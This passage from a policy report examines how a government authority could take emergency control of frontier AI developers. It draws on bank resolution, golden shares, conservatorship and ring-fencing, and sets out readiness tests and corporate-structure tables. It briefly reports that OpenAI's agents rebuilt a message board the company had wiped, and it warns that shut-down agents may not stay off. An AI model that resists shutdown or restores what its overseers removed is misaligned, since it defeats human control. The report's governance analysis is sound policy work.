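The dependencies are the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose an authority suspends every administrator on Friday night so that nobody can copy the weights. The models keep running because the machines have already unlocked the weights. On Sunday, some machines restart after a routine fault and need the key again, but nobody still has permission to release it. By Monday morning, a hospital has lost its service, although the authority had decided to keep that model running. With an accurate map of the dependencies, the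 authority would have replaced the administrators who control the key before suspending them.

The list of running agents would go out of date fastest, since staff may start and stop agents throughout the day. The developer should generate it automatically and be able to produce it at any moment. The agents must also not be able to access the off switch. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in 2026 after the company wiped it, so an authority could not assume that agents it shut down would stay off.

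### Why a frontier developer is hard to run

A former engineer at a frontier AI developer, writing as jhallard in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that a government could take control of such a company and still lose what made it valuable. Unlike steelmaking, building the next leading model has no known recipe. Success depends on luck, quick judgments that nobody writes down, and a few researchers whose skills are hard to replace. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many of the best researchers are rich enough to quit on principle. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up when jhallard wrote.

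In the essay's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model that refuses military requests. The company complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual because staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior people leave within a month. The company has to reorganise its research teams, investors become nervous and customers gradually leave. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

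Although jhallard invented these events, the mechanisms are believable, and the 2023 bridge banks also had to act immediately to keep key staff. But the government in the scenario wants to have the best models for years. An authority in an emergency would mainly need to secure the existing models, stop the dangerous ones and keep the others running for a few months. Preparation could help much more with this limited job.

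Running an existing model is more routine than inventing the next one, so engineers can write down the steps and train deputies to follow them. They could not do the same for the researchers' judgment about what to try next. The company would therefore probably lose ground during a takeover. jhallard thinks a leading model can fall behind within three months. Keeping the takeover short would limit this damage but could not prevent it.

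Retention payments agreed in advance would keep some of the staff who joined for the money. They would be less likely to keep wealthy researchers who object to what the government is doing. In jhallard's story, the first to leave are safety researchers, because the government has made the company undo their work. A legal ban on retraining models for military use might keep more of these people than a bonus would.

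Preparation would not remove a model's refusals, because they are in its weights. An authority that only wanted to secure the model or keep serving ordinary customers would have no reason to remove them. Security clearances are easier to arrange in advance. The essay warns that classified work divides a company's staff by limiting who can talk to whom, but the government could clear a few engineers and their deputies before any emergency.

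The essay also concedes that staff may lose much of their power as developers automate research. A government would struggle to coerce a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but could much more easily control one in which 15 executives oversee automated research. An authority would then depend less on persuading staff to stay and more on knowing how to direct or stop the company's AI agents.

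### From a desk exercise to a supervised handover

The Single Resolution Board, the EU's resolution authority, tests banks under multi-year programmes, which it explains in its *Operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025). It uses desk exercises, walkthroughs and dry runs. The consultancy PwC notes that these can build on each other, so that a desk exercise prepares staff for a walkthrough. An AI authority could use a similar sequence and end with a real but limited handover. The pass marks below are starting points that the authority could adjust after the first round of tests.

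| Test | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Officials use the asset map to work through an invented emergency | They find the owner, location and a working contact for every item they need within four hours |
| Spot check | Inspectors compare 60 random entries on the map with the real systems | No errors |
| Walkthrough | Deputies demonstrate how to secure the weights and stop a model | They finish from written instructions, without help from the usual engineers |
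| Data test | The developer produces its current contracts, payments, staff list and running agents on a day the authority chooses | The list of agents within one hour and everything else within 48 |
| Dry run | The developer stops an internal model, its training and its agents, then restores them | Everything stops within 90 minutes, and an independent search finds nothing still running |
| Supervised handover | The authority's team runs an older model with no essential users for 72 hours while the company's engineers watch | At most 20 minutes of downtime, no unauthorised copies, and all temporary access cancelled within an hour of the end |

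The 90-minute limit matches the time the government gave Anthropic to take down its models in June. During the handover, the developer's engineers could step in if something went wrong, but the authority's team would then fail the test. An outside observer should grade both the authority and the developer, since the exercise tests both equally.

A check of 60 entries on the map would find at least one mistake about 95 percent of the time if 5 percent of all entries were wrong, but only about 45 percent of the time if 1 percent were wrong. A spot check also can't reveal a copy of the weights that is missing from the map. To test for that, a few security staff could secretly place harmless files as large as a model in the company's storage and see whether the people who maintain the map find them.

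The European Banking Federation (2025) warned that testing can take time away from building capabilities. The federation represents the banks that have to do the work, but the warning is fair, and testing would burden small teams of AI engineers more than it would a bank. A developer could run the desk exercise and data test every few months and the handover once a year. It should also repeat the relevant tests after any change serious enough to report to the authority. In a July speech, *Testing times require time for testing*, Smith made the general point that banks have to maintain their capabilities as the firm and the market change.

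### The security cost of readiness

A company that is easy to take over may also be easy to rob. A thief could use the asset map to find the weights, or slip in during a drill, when outsiders have access. Readiness could even make a new kind of theft possible, in which someone forges a takeover order late on a Friday and pressures staff, who have practised obeying such orders, into handing over control.

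Banks have raised a similar objection to the FDIC's access discount. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the eight largest American banks, says that opening internal systems in ordinary times creates serious security risks to prepare for an unlikely event. It points out that bank regulators promised in July to "minimize collection and storage" of highly sensitive data. The Forum has an interest in the outcome, since it wants its members to receive both discounts for work they already do. But Sullivan & Cromwell also observes that the FDIC's proposal does not discuss the security risks or how to reduce them.

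The Forum suggests that FDIC staff visit banks to learn about their systems, that banks host their own data rooms, and that banks prove they can transfer files by using dummy data. These ideas would work well for AI developers. Officials could train in the developer's offices and practise securing a file of random numbers as large as the real weights.

Much of the preparation would also make theft harder. A developer cannot protect weights it has lost track of, and mapping every copy would probably reveal old ones to delete and former employees who still have access. The main danger is giving the authority permanent access, which thieves could also use, so the authority should have no working passwords until a takeover begins.

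One way to arrange emergency access is to split the key into five pieces, any three of which would be enough to get in. The company and the authority would hold two pieces each, and a court would hold the fifth. The authority could not get in alone, and a thief who stole both its pieces would still need a third. If the company's managers refused to cooperate, the authority and the court could get in together. A forged order would not provide access. The drawback is that a judge would have to be available at any hour.

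Misuse by the government is harder to prevent. An official who seized a developer now to exploit its models would risk the decline that jhallard describes, and preparation would reduce that risk. However, a lack of preparation did not stop the government from intervening in 2026. That lack also made the June order more damaging, because Anthropic could not cut off only the users the order covered.

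The best protection is to prepare only for what an emergency requires. The authority would rehearse securing, stopping and serving models, but not training them. An official who wanted to turn a model into a weapon would still need the company's researchers, who could refuse or resign. This protection will weaken as developers automate their research, because a government that controlled the company's AI agents would need fewer willing people.

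## Bail-in, golden shares and other dormant control rights

An authority needs a legal instrument that gives it control before it can run an AI developer, however well the developer has prepared. Bail-in transfers ownership of a failing bank to its creditors. Governments have also taken special rights such as golden shares, which give the holder a veto or other powers out of proportion to the shares' economic value. For a solvent AI developer, the most promising instrument is a contingent control right, which stays dormant until a defined event occurs and then lets its holder vote, veto decisions or appoint managers.

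### How bail-in works

Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000. It owes 820 in ordinary liabilities, such as deposits and suppliers' bills, and 100 in bail-in bonds, which leaves its shareholders with equity of 80. It then loses 90 on its loans.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 910 | 910 |
| Ordinary liabilities | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Bail-in bonds | 100 | 100 | 0 |
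| Equity | 80 | −10 | 90 |

The loss wipes out the shareholders and leaves the bank owing 10 more than it owns. The authority cancels the old shares and turns the bonds into new ones. The bank has assets of 910 and now owes 820, so the new shares are worth 90. An investor who held bonds of 10 now owns a tenth of the bank, worth 9. Depositors lose nothing, and equity rises to 9.9 percent of assets, from 8 percent before the loss.

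This works only if the bank has enough debt of the right kind. Under a standard from the FSB (2015), the largest global banks must have total loss-absorbing capacity, meaning equity plus suitable debt, of at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets and at least 6.75 percent of their leverage exposure, a broader measure close to total assets. If the bank in the example had risk-weighted assets of 600, it would need 108 to meet the 18 percent minimum and would have 180. The debt must be long-term, and holders must not be able to demand early repayment. It must also rank below operational liabilities, so that losses reach investors before depositors and suppliers. A later FSB review found that most jurisdictions do not firmly require any of the total to be debt, although the Federal Reserve's *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity, Long-Term Debt, and Clean Holding Company Requirements* requires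 some of it to be.

Contingent convertible bonds absorb losses earlier, while the bank is still open. Their contracts set a trigger, usually a fall in the bank's core capital ratio, at which the bonds become shares or lose their value. For bonds that count as additional tier 1 (AT1) capital, international rules require a trigger of at least 5.125 percent of risk-weighted assets. British and Swiss banks have often used 7 percent. The bank in the example starts with a ratio of 13.3 percent. If its risk-weighted assets stayed at 600, a loss of 38 would reduce the ratio to 7 percent, and a loss of about 49 would reduce it to 5.125 percent.

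### The Credit Suisse bonds in court

In March 2023, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. The bonds did not convert into shares, so their holders got nothing, while the shareholders received UBS stock. About 3,000 investors appealed. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order on October 1, 2025, according to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025).

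The contract allowed a write-off in a "viability event", for example if the state gave the bank aid to improve its capital. The court found that no such event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had supplied cash rather than capital. That Sunday afternoon, Credit Suisse itself had written in an email that the terms did not permit a write-off. FINMA also relied on an article that the government had added to an emergency ordinance that same day. The court held the article unconstitutional, partly because it took property without full compensation.

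The cdbf.ch legal commentary *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) finds this reasoning too formal. Customers had lost confidence in the bank, which would sooner or later have destroyed its capital as well. UBS agreed to the merger only with a cushion of about CHF 25 billion, of which the write-off supplied CHF 16 billion. The commentary also notes that the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value before that weekend. Compensation at that price would be about CHF 5 billion.

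The court has not decided whether to reverse the write-off. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the bond case was still pending in late October 2026. By then the Supreme Court had upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a separate decision that also upheld the use of emergency powers. These decisions don't settle the bond case, but they suggest that FINMA has a reasonable chance of winning its appeal.

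Whoever wins, investors will have spent more than three years not knowing whether the order was lawful. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty with AI developers by defining the power and the event that triggers it in advance.

### Creditors as owners of an AI developer

Bail-in would give a government little control over an AI developer, because it makes the creditors the new owners. In an American bank resolution, the FDIC's control comes from its appointment as receiver.

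A leading developer may also have little debt to convert. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and a private sale added about $117 billion. Anthropic had also issued notes, but these became shares. Suppose a developer has assets of 1,000, ordinary liabilities of 150, bonds of 20 and equity of 830. The loss of 90 that ruined the bank would leave the developer with equity of 740. Bondholders would lose nothing until the company's losses exceeded 830.

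Anthropic's obligations are mostly future payments, including $417 billion in leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. If an authority converted these claims into shares, the suppliers would become the owners. Some of them compete with Anthropic, and any of them might stop supplying it once the payments it owed them were cancelled. Bank rules protect operational liabilities from bail-in for much the same reason.

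Congress could require developers to issue bail-in bonds, which would help pay for an insolvency, but bondholders would have no particular skill at securing model weights.

### Golden shares in US Steel and Europe

When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government made a golden share a condition of approving the deal. The share lets its holder appoint one director and veto certain decisions. According to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), these include moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, cutting base salaries before 2031, reducing a promised $10.8 billion of investment, and closing most plants before 2036. The plant at Granite City, Illinois, is protected only through 2027.

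U.S. Steel's charter names Donald Trump as the person whose consent the company needs while he is president. Under any later president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The full agreement is not public. In November 2025, Trump delegated his vetoes to one Commerce Department official and appointed another as a director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

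A veto cannot make managers act. An official with a golden share in an AI developer could block a model release or a sale of the company, but could not dismiss a careless head of security or make the staff look for a stolen copy of the weights. The veto would also be harder to enforce than at a steel company. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes a clause in US Steel's charter that makes anything done without the required consent "null and void". A court could use such a clause to undo the sale of a steel mill, but voiding a model's release would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

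European governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatised, and the EU's Court of Justice has limited them since 2002 because they discourage investors from other member states. That year it struck down France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which let ministers block large shareholdings and asset sales without stating any criteria. It upheld Belgium's shares in two gas companies. Belgian ministers could object only to specific decisions about strategic assets, and only to protect energy supplies. They had to act within fixed deadlines and give reasons that a court could review. The court later struck down Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA and parts of a German law that protected Volkswagen.

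These rulings do not bind the United States, but the Belgian conditions would make a good model for an AI law. US Steel's golden share would probably fail them because its published terms list the decisions it covers but appear to set no grounds for refusing consent.

### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Intel

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee them. In July 2008 Congress gave a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the power to place either company in conservatorship, and in September the agency placed both in it. The agency took over the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders and replaced their chief executives, while both companies kept operating.

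The Treasury promised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac up to $100 billion each. In return it received preferred shares and warrants. The warrants gave it the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's ordinary shares, at a fixed price close to zero, until September 2028. As of 2025 the Treasury had not used them, and it did not need to, because the conservatorship already gave the government control. This is encouraging for an AI law because it shows that a government can run a company without buying it.

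The conservatorship also shows the risks of a government takeover. In 2012 the Treasury and the agency changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the government. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the 2008 law let the agency put the public's interests ahead of theirs. In 2023 a jury awarded investors $612 million in a separate contract case. Congress had set no deadline for returning the companies to their owners, and the government still controlled both in 2025.

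The government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel gives it much less power. In August 2025, the government acquired up to 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except on a few matters, such as actions that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It has no board seat and no special right to information.

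The deal also gave the government a dormant right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. This trigger is well chosen because anyone can check whether it has happened. The right is weak, though, because the government would have to pay $4.8 billion for the shares and the same voting limits would apply to them.

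### The 2026 proposals for AI companies

The 5 percent stake that OpenAI discussed giving the government was mainly a way to share profits. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that the shares would have gone into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI has announced no voting rights or board seats attached to the stake.

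Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the government both votes and a financial stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in voting shares. Sanders wants the government to use its votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", and his office expects the fund to pay every American $1,000 a year. Trump has talked about "partnerships" that share profits with the public but has not given terms. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already held stakes in about 20 companies.

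Sanders's plan would give the government a say in every large developer even when there is no emergency. American Action Forum's *AI* objects that officials on the boards of competing companies would tend to manage the whole industry instead of making each company compete. American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors for this reason.

R Street opposes all such stakes and bases its case on three European companies. It blames the German state's holding in Deutsche Telekom for the country's slow broadband, because the company could rely on political support to protect its old copper network. After Airbus's A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country would lose jobs. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault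 from 15 to almost 20 percent, then used its votes to defeat a resolution that Renault's board supported.

The German example is weak because R Street contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where the Norwegian and Swedish states were also the largest shareholders in their countries' main telephone companies. R Street also concedes that Airbus succeeded in challenging Boeing. Renault is much better evidence that a government will override a board when it can. But in all three cases the state held ordinary shares with a permanent vote, so they are stronger evidence against Sanders's plan than against a dormant right.

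US Steel is the closest precedent, and it supports R Street's view. The government justified its golden share on national security grounds, and within months it used the share to keep the Granite City plant open. If officials held a similar veto over an AI developer, they might use it to protect jobs or influence what a model tells people about politics.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

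Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic designed the trust's power to grow as the company aged and raised money, and directors chosen by the trust first became a majority in April 2026. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

The seven founders control another share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. It elects the other three directors and lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The voting shares that the public can buy carry the remaining 49.9 percent, so even if the government bought all of them, it could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.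 Sanders's bill would therefore need to override Anthropic's charter to have its intended effect.

The trust could replace a board that ignored a danger, but it would be a poor substitute for a resolution authority. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees have no role in daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They cannot send anyone in to take over a data centre. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust's governing agreement was not public in October, so outsiders could not check how easily that might happen.

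When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it gave its non-profit foundation the right to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and gave a safety committee the power to halt releases. The power to halt releases is closer to what an emergency requires, but the committee's members belong to OpenAI themselves.

| Instrument | Economic stake | Votes and vetoes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
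| Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | None | All powers of directors and shareholders | After the regulator appoints itself |
| Warrants in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Up to 79.9% | Ordinary votes, once the Treasury buys the shares | Any time until September 2028 |
| US Steel golden share | None | Vetoes and one director | Now; some vetoes expire |
| Intel shares | 9.9% | Must usually follow the board | Now |
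| Intel warrants | 240.5 million more shares | Same limits as the shares | If Intel owns less than 51% of its foundry business |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | None announced | From the transfer of shares |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Full votes and board seats | From the transfer of shares |
| Anthropic's Class T share | None | Elects four of seven directors | Now |

### A dormant share for an AI developer

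Congress could require every designated developer to issue one special share to the resolution authority. The share would combine the form of Anthropic's Class T share, the clearly defined trigger in Intel's warrants and the legal limits on Belgium's golden shares.

| Term | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Holder | The resolution authority as an institution, never a named person; it cannot sell or lend the share |
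| Economic rights | None |
| While dormant | No votes, vetoes or directors |
| Activating event | One of the law's takeover triggers, such as defying an order to block a model; the authority must certify it in writing, with evidence |
| First 72 hours | Vetoes over releasing a model, copying, moving or deleting weights, and selling the company; inspectors may see everything |
| After a judge approves | Three extra directors with a majority of the board's votes, who can replace the chief executive |
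| Duration | 90 days, which a judge may extend once by another 90 |
| Forbidden uses | Retraining models for the government, giving weights to other agencies, and dictating what models say on political subjects |
| Challenges | The board, any dismissed executive, or holders of 1 percent of the shares may go to court at any time |

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others. The authority could add three directors with three votes each to a board of seven, giving them nine of the sixteen votes. The existing directors would keep their seats and could still advise and object. When the 90 or 180 days ended, the three would leave and the old board would regain control without an election or a sale.

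Suppose a developer keeps running a model the government has ordered it to block. At 5 p.m. on Friday the authority certifies the breach, and the authority's vetoes take effect. They lapse at 5 p.m. on Monday unless a judge finds substantial evidence that the breach occurred and that a milder order would not be enough. If the judge finds both, the three directors take their seats that evening. They appoint a chief executive from a list the authority has already vetted, and the model goes offline.

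Suppliers and staff would still be dealing with the same company. Shareholders who sued over a fall in the share price would have a weaker case than the Credit Suisse bondholders, because the terms would have been public before they invested.

Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who could sue the three directors for shutting down a profitable model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must already weigh the interests of people its actions affect, but not every developer is one. Congress would have to protect the three when they acted to remove the danger, as the 2008 housing law protected the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

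Developers would have little reason to accept the share voluntarily. Nippon Steel agreed to one because it needed approval for a merger, and Intel warned investors that the government's stake might put off future partners. A dormant share should worry partners less, but officials could still threaten to activate it whenever they wanted a favour. Publishing each certification, without the security details, would discourage unjustified ones. Private threats would be harder to police, so the law should require the company's board to report them to the inspector general.

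The share must also be issued by the right company in a group, since controlling the parent would help little if a separate affiliate holds the weights. The share would work only if the staff obeyed the new directors. If the managers locked them out or began copying the weights abroad, the authority could not wait for a vote on the board. It would need the power to enter the buildings and take over at once, which only a conservatorship or receivership under a new statute could provide.

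## Taking control of a corporate group or of one unit inside it

A special share or a conservatorship gives an authority control of a particular company, so the law has to specify which one. OpenAI and Anthropic exist to develop AI, and an authority could take control of either at or near the top of its corporate structure. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI belong to groups that also operate search engines, run social networks or launch rockets. For complicated groups, bank regulators decide in advance which companies would go through resolution. Some countries also make banks separate certain activities before anything goes wrong.

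### Single point of entry

A large American bank's business lines often span several legal entities. A trading desk might record its deals in a London company, borrow through a New York one and use computers that belong to a third. The FDIC found it very difficult to put one of these entities into resolution without disrupting the others.

A single-point-of-entry resolution avoids this by acting only on the parent and keeping the subsidiaries open. The parent's investors lose money first, because they have a claim only on what the subsidiaries are worth after paying their own creditors. With one main proceeding, the FDIC can also rely on the group's own staff and systems. By 2019 the eight largest American banks had all chosen this approach for the bankruptcies in their living wills.

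The parent needs enough long-term debt to absorb the losses, and few other obligations. Federal Reserve rules require a "clean" holding company, which can't borrow short-term from outsiders or sign derivatives contracts with them. The people whose cooperation the group needs immediately after a takeover therefore deal mainly with the subsidiaries.

The parent's money must also reach the subsidiary that needs it. Suppose a group has subsidiaries in New York, London and Hong Kong, and has set aside 60 units of money to repair them. If it places 20 in each and Hong Kong loses 35, Hong Kong is 15 short while 40 sits in the other two. If the parent keeps all 60, it can cover the loss, but regulators in London and Hong Kong must trust it to send the money. A regulator who doubts this may freeze the local subsidiary's assets, which could start to break up the group. Groups usually place some of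 the money in subsidiaries in advance and keep the rest at the parent.

Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that the parent's investors could not supply enough money and that taxpayers might pay for another bailout. This objection matters less for a solvent AI developer, which has no losses to cover.

### HSBC and multiple point of entry

HSBC's *Group structure* describes the British bank as a multiple-point-of-entry group. The parent, HSBC Holdings, owns subsidiaries that local regulators supervise as banks, insurers or securities firms, but it is not itself a regulated bank. HSBC divides most of its business into European, Asian and American groups for resolution. It also files a living will, the *2025 U.S. Resolution Plan*, with American regulators.

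Each of the three groups has its own loss-absorbing debt. If the Asian group failed, the authorities could resolve it there and leave the other two open. But this independence also means that money cannot move as freely between the groups. At the end of 2021 HSBC had $880 billion in assets it could quickly turn into cash, but $172 billion of this, about a fifth, could be moved around the group only to a limited extent, according to HSBC (2022).

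This approach requires less trust between countries, because no regulator has to wait for a foreign parent to send money. But regulators still have to agree on which part of the group should issue the debt. GlobalCapital's *TLAC is failing its ultimate test* describes a dispute in which banks were encouraged to issue such debt locally while the Federal Reserve wanted the parent to issue all of it.

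Shared services are another difficulty, because three groups can't fail separately if they all depend on computers that belong to one of them. According to HSBC (2024), one of the bank's main preparations is a global structure of service companies designed to keep operations running in a resolution.

The FSB (2013) published guidance on choosing between the two strategies. According to the FDIC, most authorities outside the United States use a single point of entry for highly integrated groups. A frontier AI developer is also highly integrated. Its offices in different countries depend on the same model weights, researchers and computing power, so a foreign subsidiary could not operate for long without the rest of the group.

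### Where an authority would enter each developer

The table shows the company at the top of each group and what the government would control if it entered there.

| Developer | Top company | Who controls the board | What a takeover at the top would include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | The AI business, plus a large charity if the authority entered at the Foundation |
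| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | A trust elects the majority; the founders control the other seats | The AI business |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google's two founders, through shares with extra votes | Search, YouTube, Android, advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Meta Platforms | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Rockets, Starlink satellites and the social network X |

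OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. An authority should take control of OpenAI Group, not the Foundation, because it has no reason to run a charity. But it would also have to suspend the Foundation's right to replace directors, or the Foundation could dismiss the ones the government appointed. Not For Private Gain's *November update* adds that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive, so the law should suspend everyone else's right to remove them too.

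Another advantage of taking control below the Foundation is that OpenAI's safety committee would stay outside the takeover and could watch what the government did with the models. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. This structure may soon change, since OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

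Anthropic, PBC is the listed company and has no foundation above it. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in a public offering that closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of shares: the trust's share, the founders' share, the public's voting shares, non-voting shares held mainly by business partners, and employee shares that vote only on limited matters. An authority could suspend the rights of all five classes with one order.

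However, Anthropic, PBC is both a holding company and the company that American customers sign up with, so if it went into receivership, a hospital could have a contract with the failed company. Anthropic could solve this by creating a new parent that did nothing except own its shares. A conservatorship would be simpler, since it does not require the company to fail.

Taking control of the parent company would go much too far at Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. In its annual reports, Alphabet doesn't treat Google DeepMind as a separate business and counts the development of general AI models among the group's shared costs. The models run inside Google's search engine, office software and phones. Officials who took over Alphabet to reach them would also control a search engine that billions of people use to find information, and a cloud business that supplies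 other AI developers, including Anthropic. R Street's worry about free speech would be very hard to answer in this case.

Meta presents the same problem. Its annual reports divide the company into apps and virtual reality, with AI spread across both. A government that took over Meta because of a dangerous model would also control Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, possibly during an election.

xAI shows how quickly a developer's position can change. It was a separate company until it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and it took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. The share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that Class B holders had about 87 percent of all votes in October.

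When the two companies merged, AI was a small part of the combined business. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that AI brought in $3.2 billion in 2025, compared with $11.4 billion from satellite internet and $4 billion from a space business that carries crews for NASA. By the third quarter of 2026, AI revenue had reached $7.6 billion and overtaken Starlink's. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes this partly to computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. If those deals are for computing power, a takeover of SpaceX could also interrupt the work of two competitors.

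In these groups, the government could try to take over only the subsidiary that employs the AI staff. But that subsidiary may not own the weights, the chips or the contracts. For this approach to work, the group would have to put the staff and these assets in one subsidiary beforehand.

### How regulators separate parts of a bank

Britain's ring-fence separates household banking from the rest of a banking group. An independent commission led by the economist John Vickers recommended it in 2011, Parliament passed the law in 2013, and banks had to comply by January 2019. The rules originally covered groups with more than £25 billion in deposits from individuals and small businesses. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted groups that do little trading.

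The ring-fenced bank holds these deposits and can't trade securities for its own profit or do most kinds of business with other financial firms. It deals with the rest of its group on market terms, and no more than a third of its directors may come from elsewhere in the group. It can buy essential services from another company inside the ring fence, an outside supplier or a separate service company within the group, but it can't depend on the investment bank for them, because the investment bank might fail first.

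American law limits what a bank can do for its affiliates, such as a sister securities firm, though it does not require a ring-fence like Britain's. Under section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, a bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain other transactions, can't exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital, and the limit for all affiliates combined is 20 percent. The bank must also take collateral for the loans. Section 23B requires such dealings to be on terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company.

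The European Commission proposed in 2014 that the largest banks separate some of their trading, but it dropped the proposal in 2017 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree. Resolution authorities kept their narrower power to order changes to a particular bank's structure.

### What the fence has cost and achieved

The Vickers commission expected its package, which included higher capital requirements as well as ring-fencing, to cost British banks £4 billion to £7 billion before tax and the economy £1 billion to £3 billion each year. HSBC reported roughly $1 billion of restructuring costs from 2016 to 2018, mostly for setting up its ring-fenced bank and partly for Brexit.

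Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, economists at the Bank of England, found in 2020 that the fence had also shifted banks inside the regime towards mortgages and away from credit lines and underwriting for large companies. Mortgages became cheaper, but the market became more concentrated and smaller lenders took more risk. A fence around an AI unit could have similar side effects, for example if the parent moved its best chips and engineers to whichever side had fewer rules.

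The benefits are harder to measure because no ring-fenced bank has failed. An official review led by Keith Skeoch concluded in 2022 that ring-fencing was worth keeping for the time being but would become less useful as resolution planning improved. It recommended eventually letting the authorities exempt banks that they could resolve without ring-fencing. In 2025 the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the government to abolish ring-fencing. Barclays disagreed, and in July the government announced another review.

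Officials have also made exceptions under pressure. When HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought SVB's British subsidiary in March 2023, the government exempted the subsidiary from some of the rules, partly so that HSBC could fund it. The law professor Saule Omarova has documented that the Federal Reserve repeatedly waived the section 23A limits during the 2008 crisis to let banks support their affiliates. These exemptions helped contain panics. But a similar exemption for an AI unit might let the weights out, and officials could not be sure of recovering every copy.

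### Drawing a fence around an AI unit

Suppose a company runs a search engine, a cloud business and a laboratory that trains frontier models. Suppose also that Congress requires it to move the laboratory into a subsidiary that an authority could take over without taking over the rest of the company. The table shows one way to draw the boundary.

| Asset | Inside the AI company | With the rest of the group | What crosses, and at what price |
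|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who train or test frontier models, or can reach their weights | Search, advertising, phone and sales staff | Payroll, buildings and legal help, at cost |
| Weights | Every copy of a frontier model, including earlier checkpoints | Smaller models that have passed a safety test | The group's products send questions and receive answers, at the price large outside customers pay |
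| Chips | Enough to secure the models and keep essential services running | The rest of the fleet | Extra computing for training, at the cloud business's rate for large outside customers |
| Data | Training data, test results and records of how people use the models | Customers' emails, photos and search histories | Licences for particular data sets, at a price an independent valuer sets |
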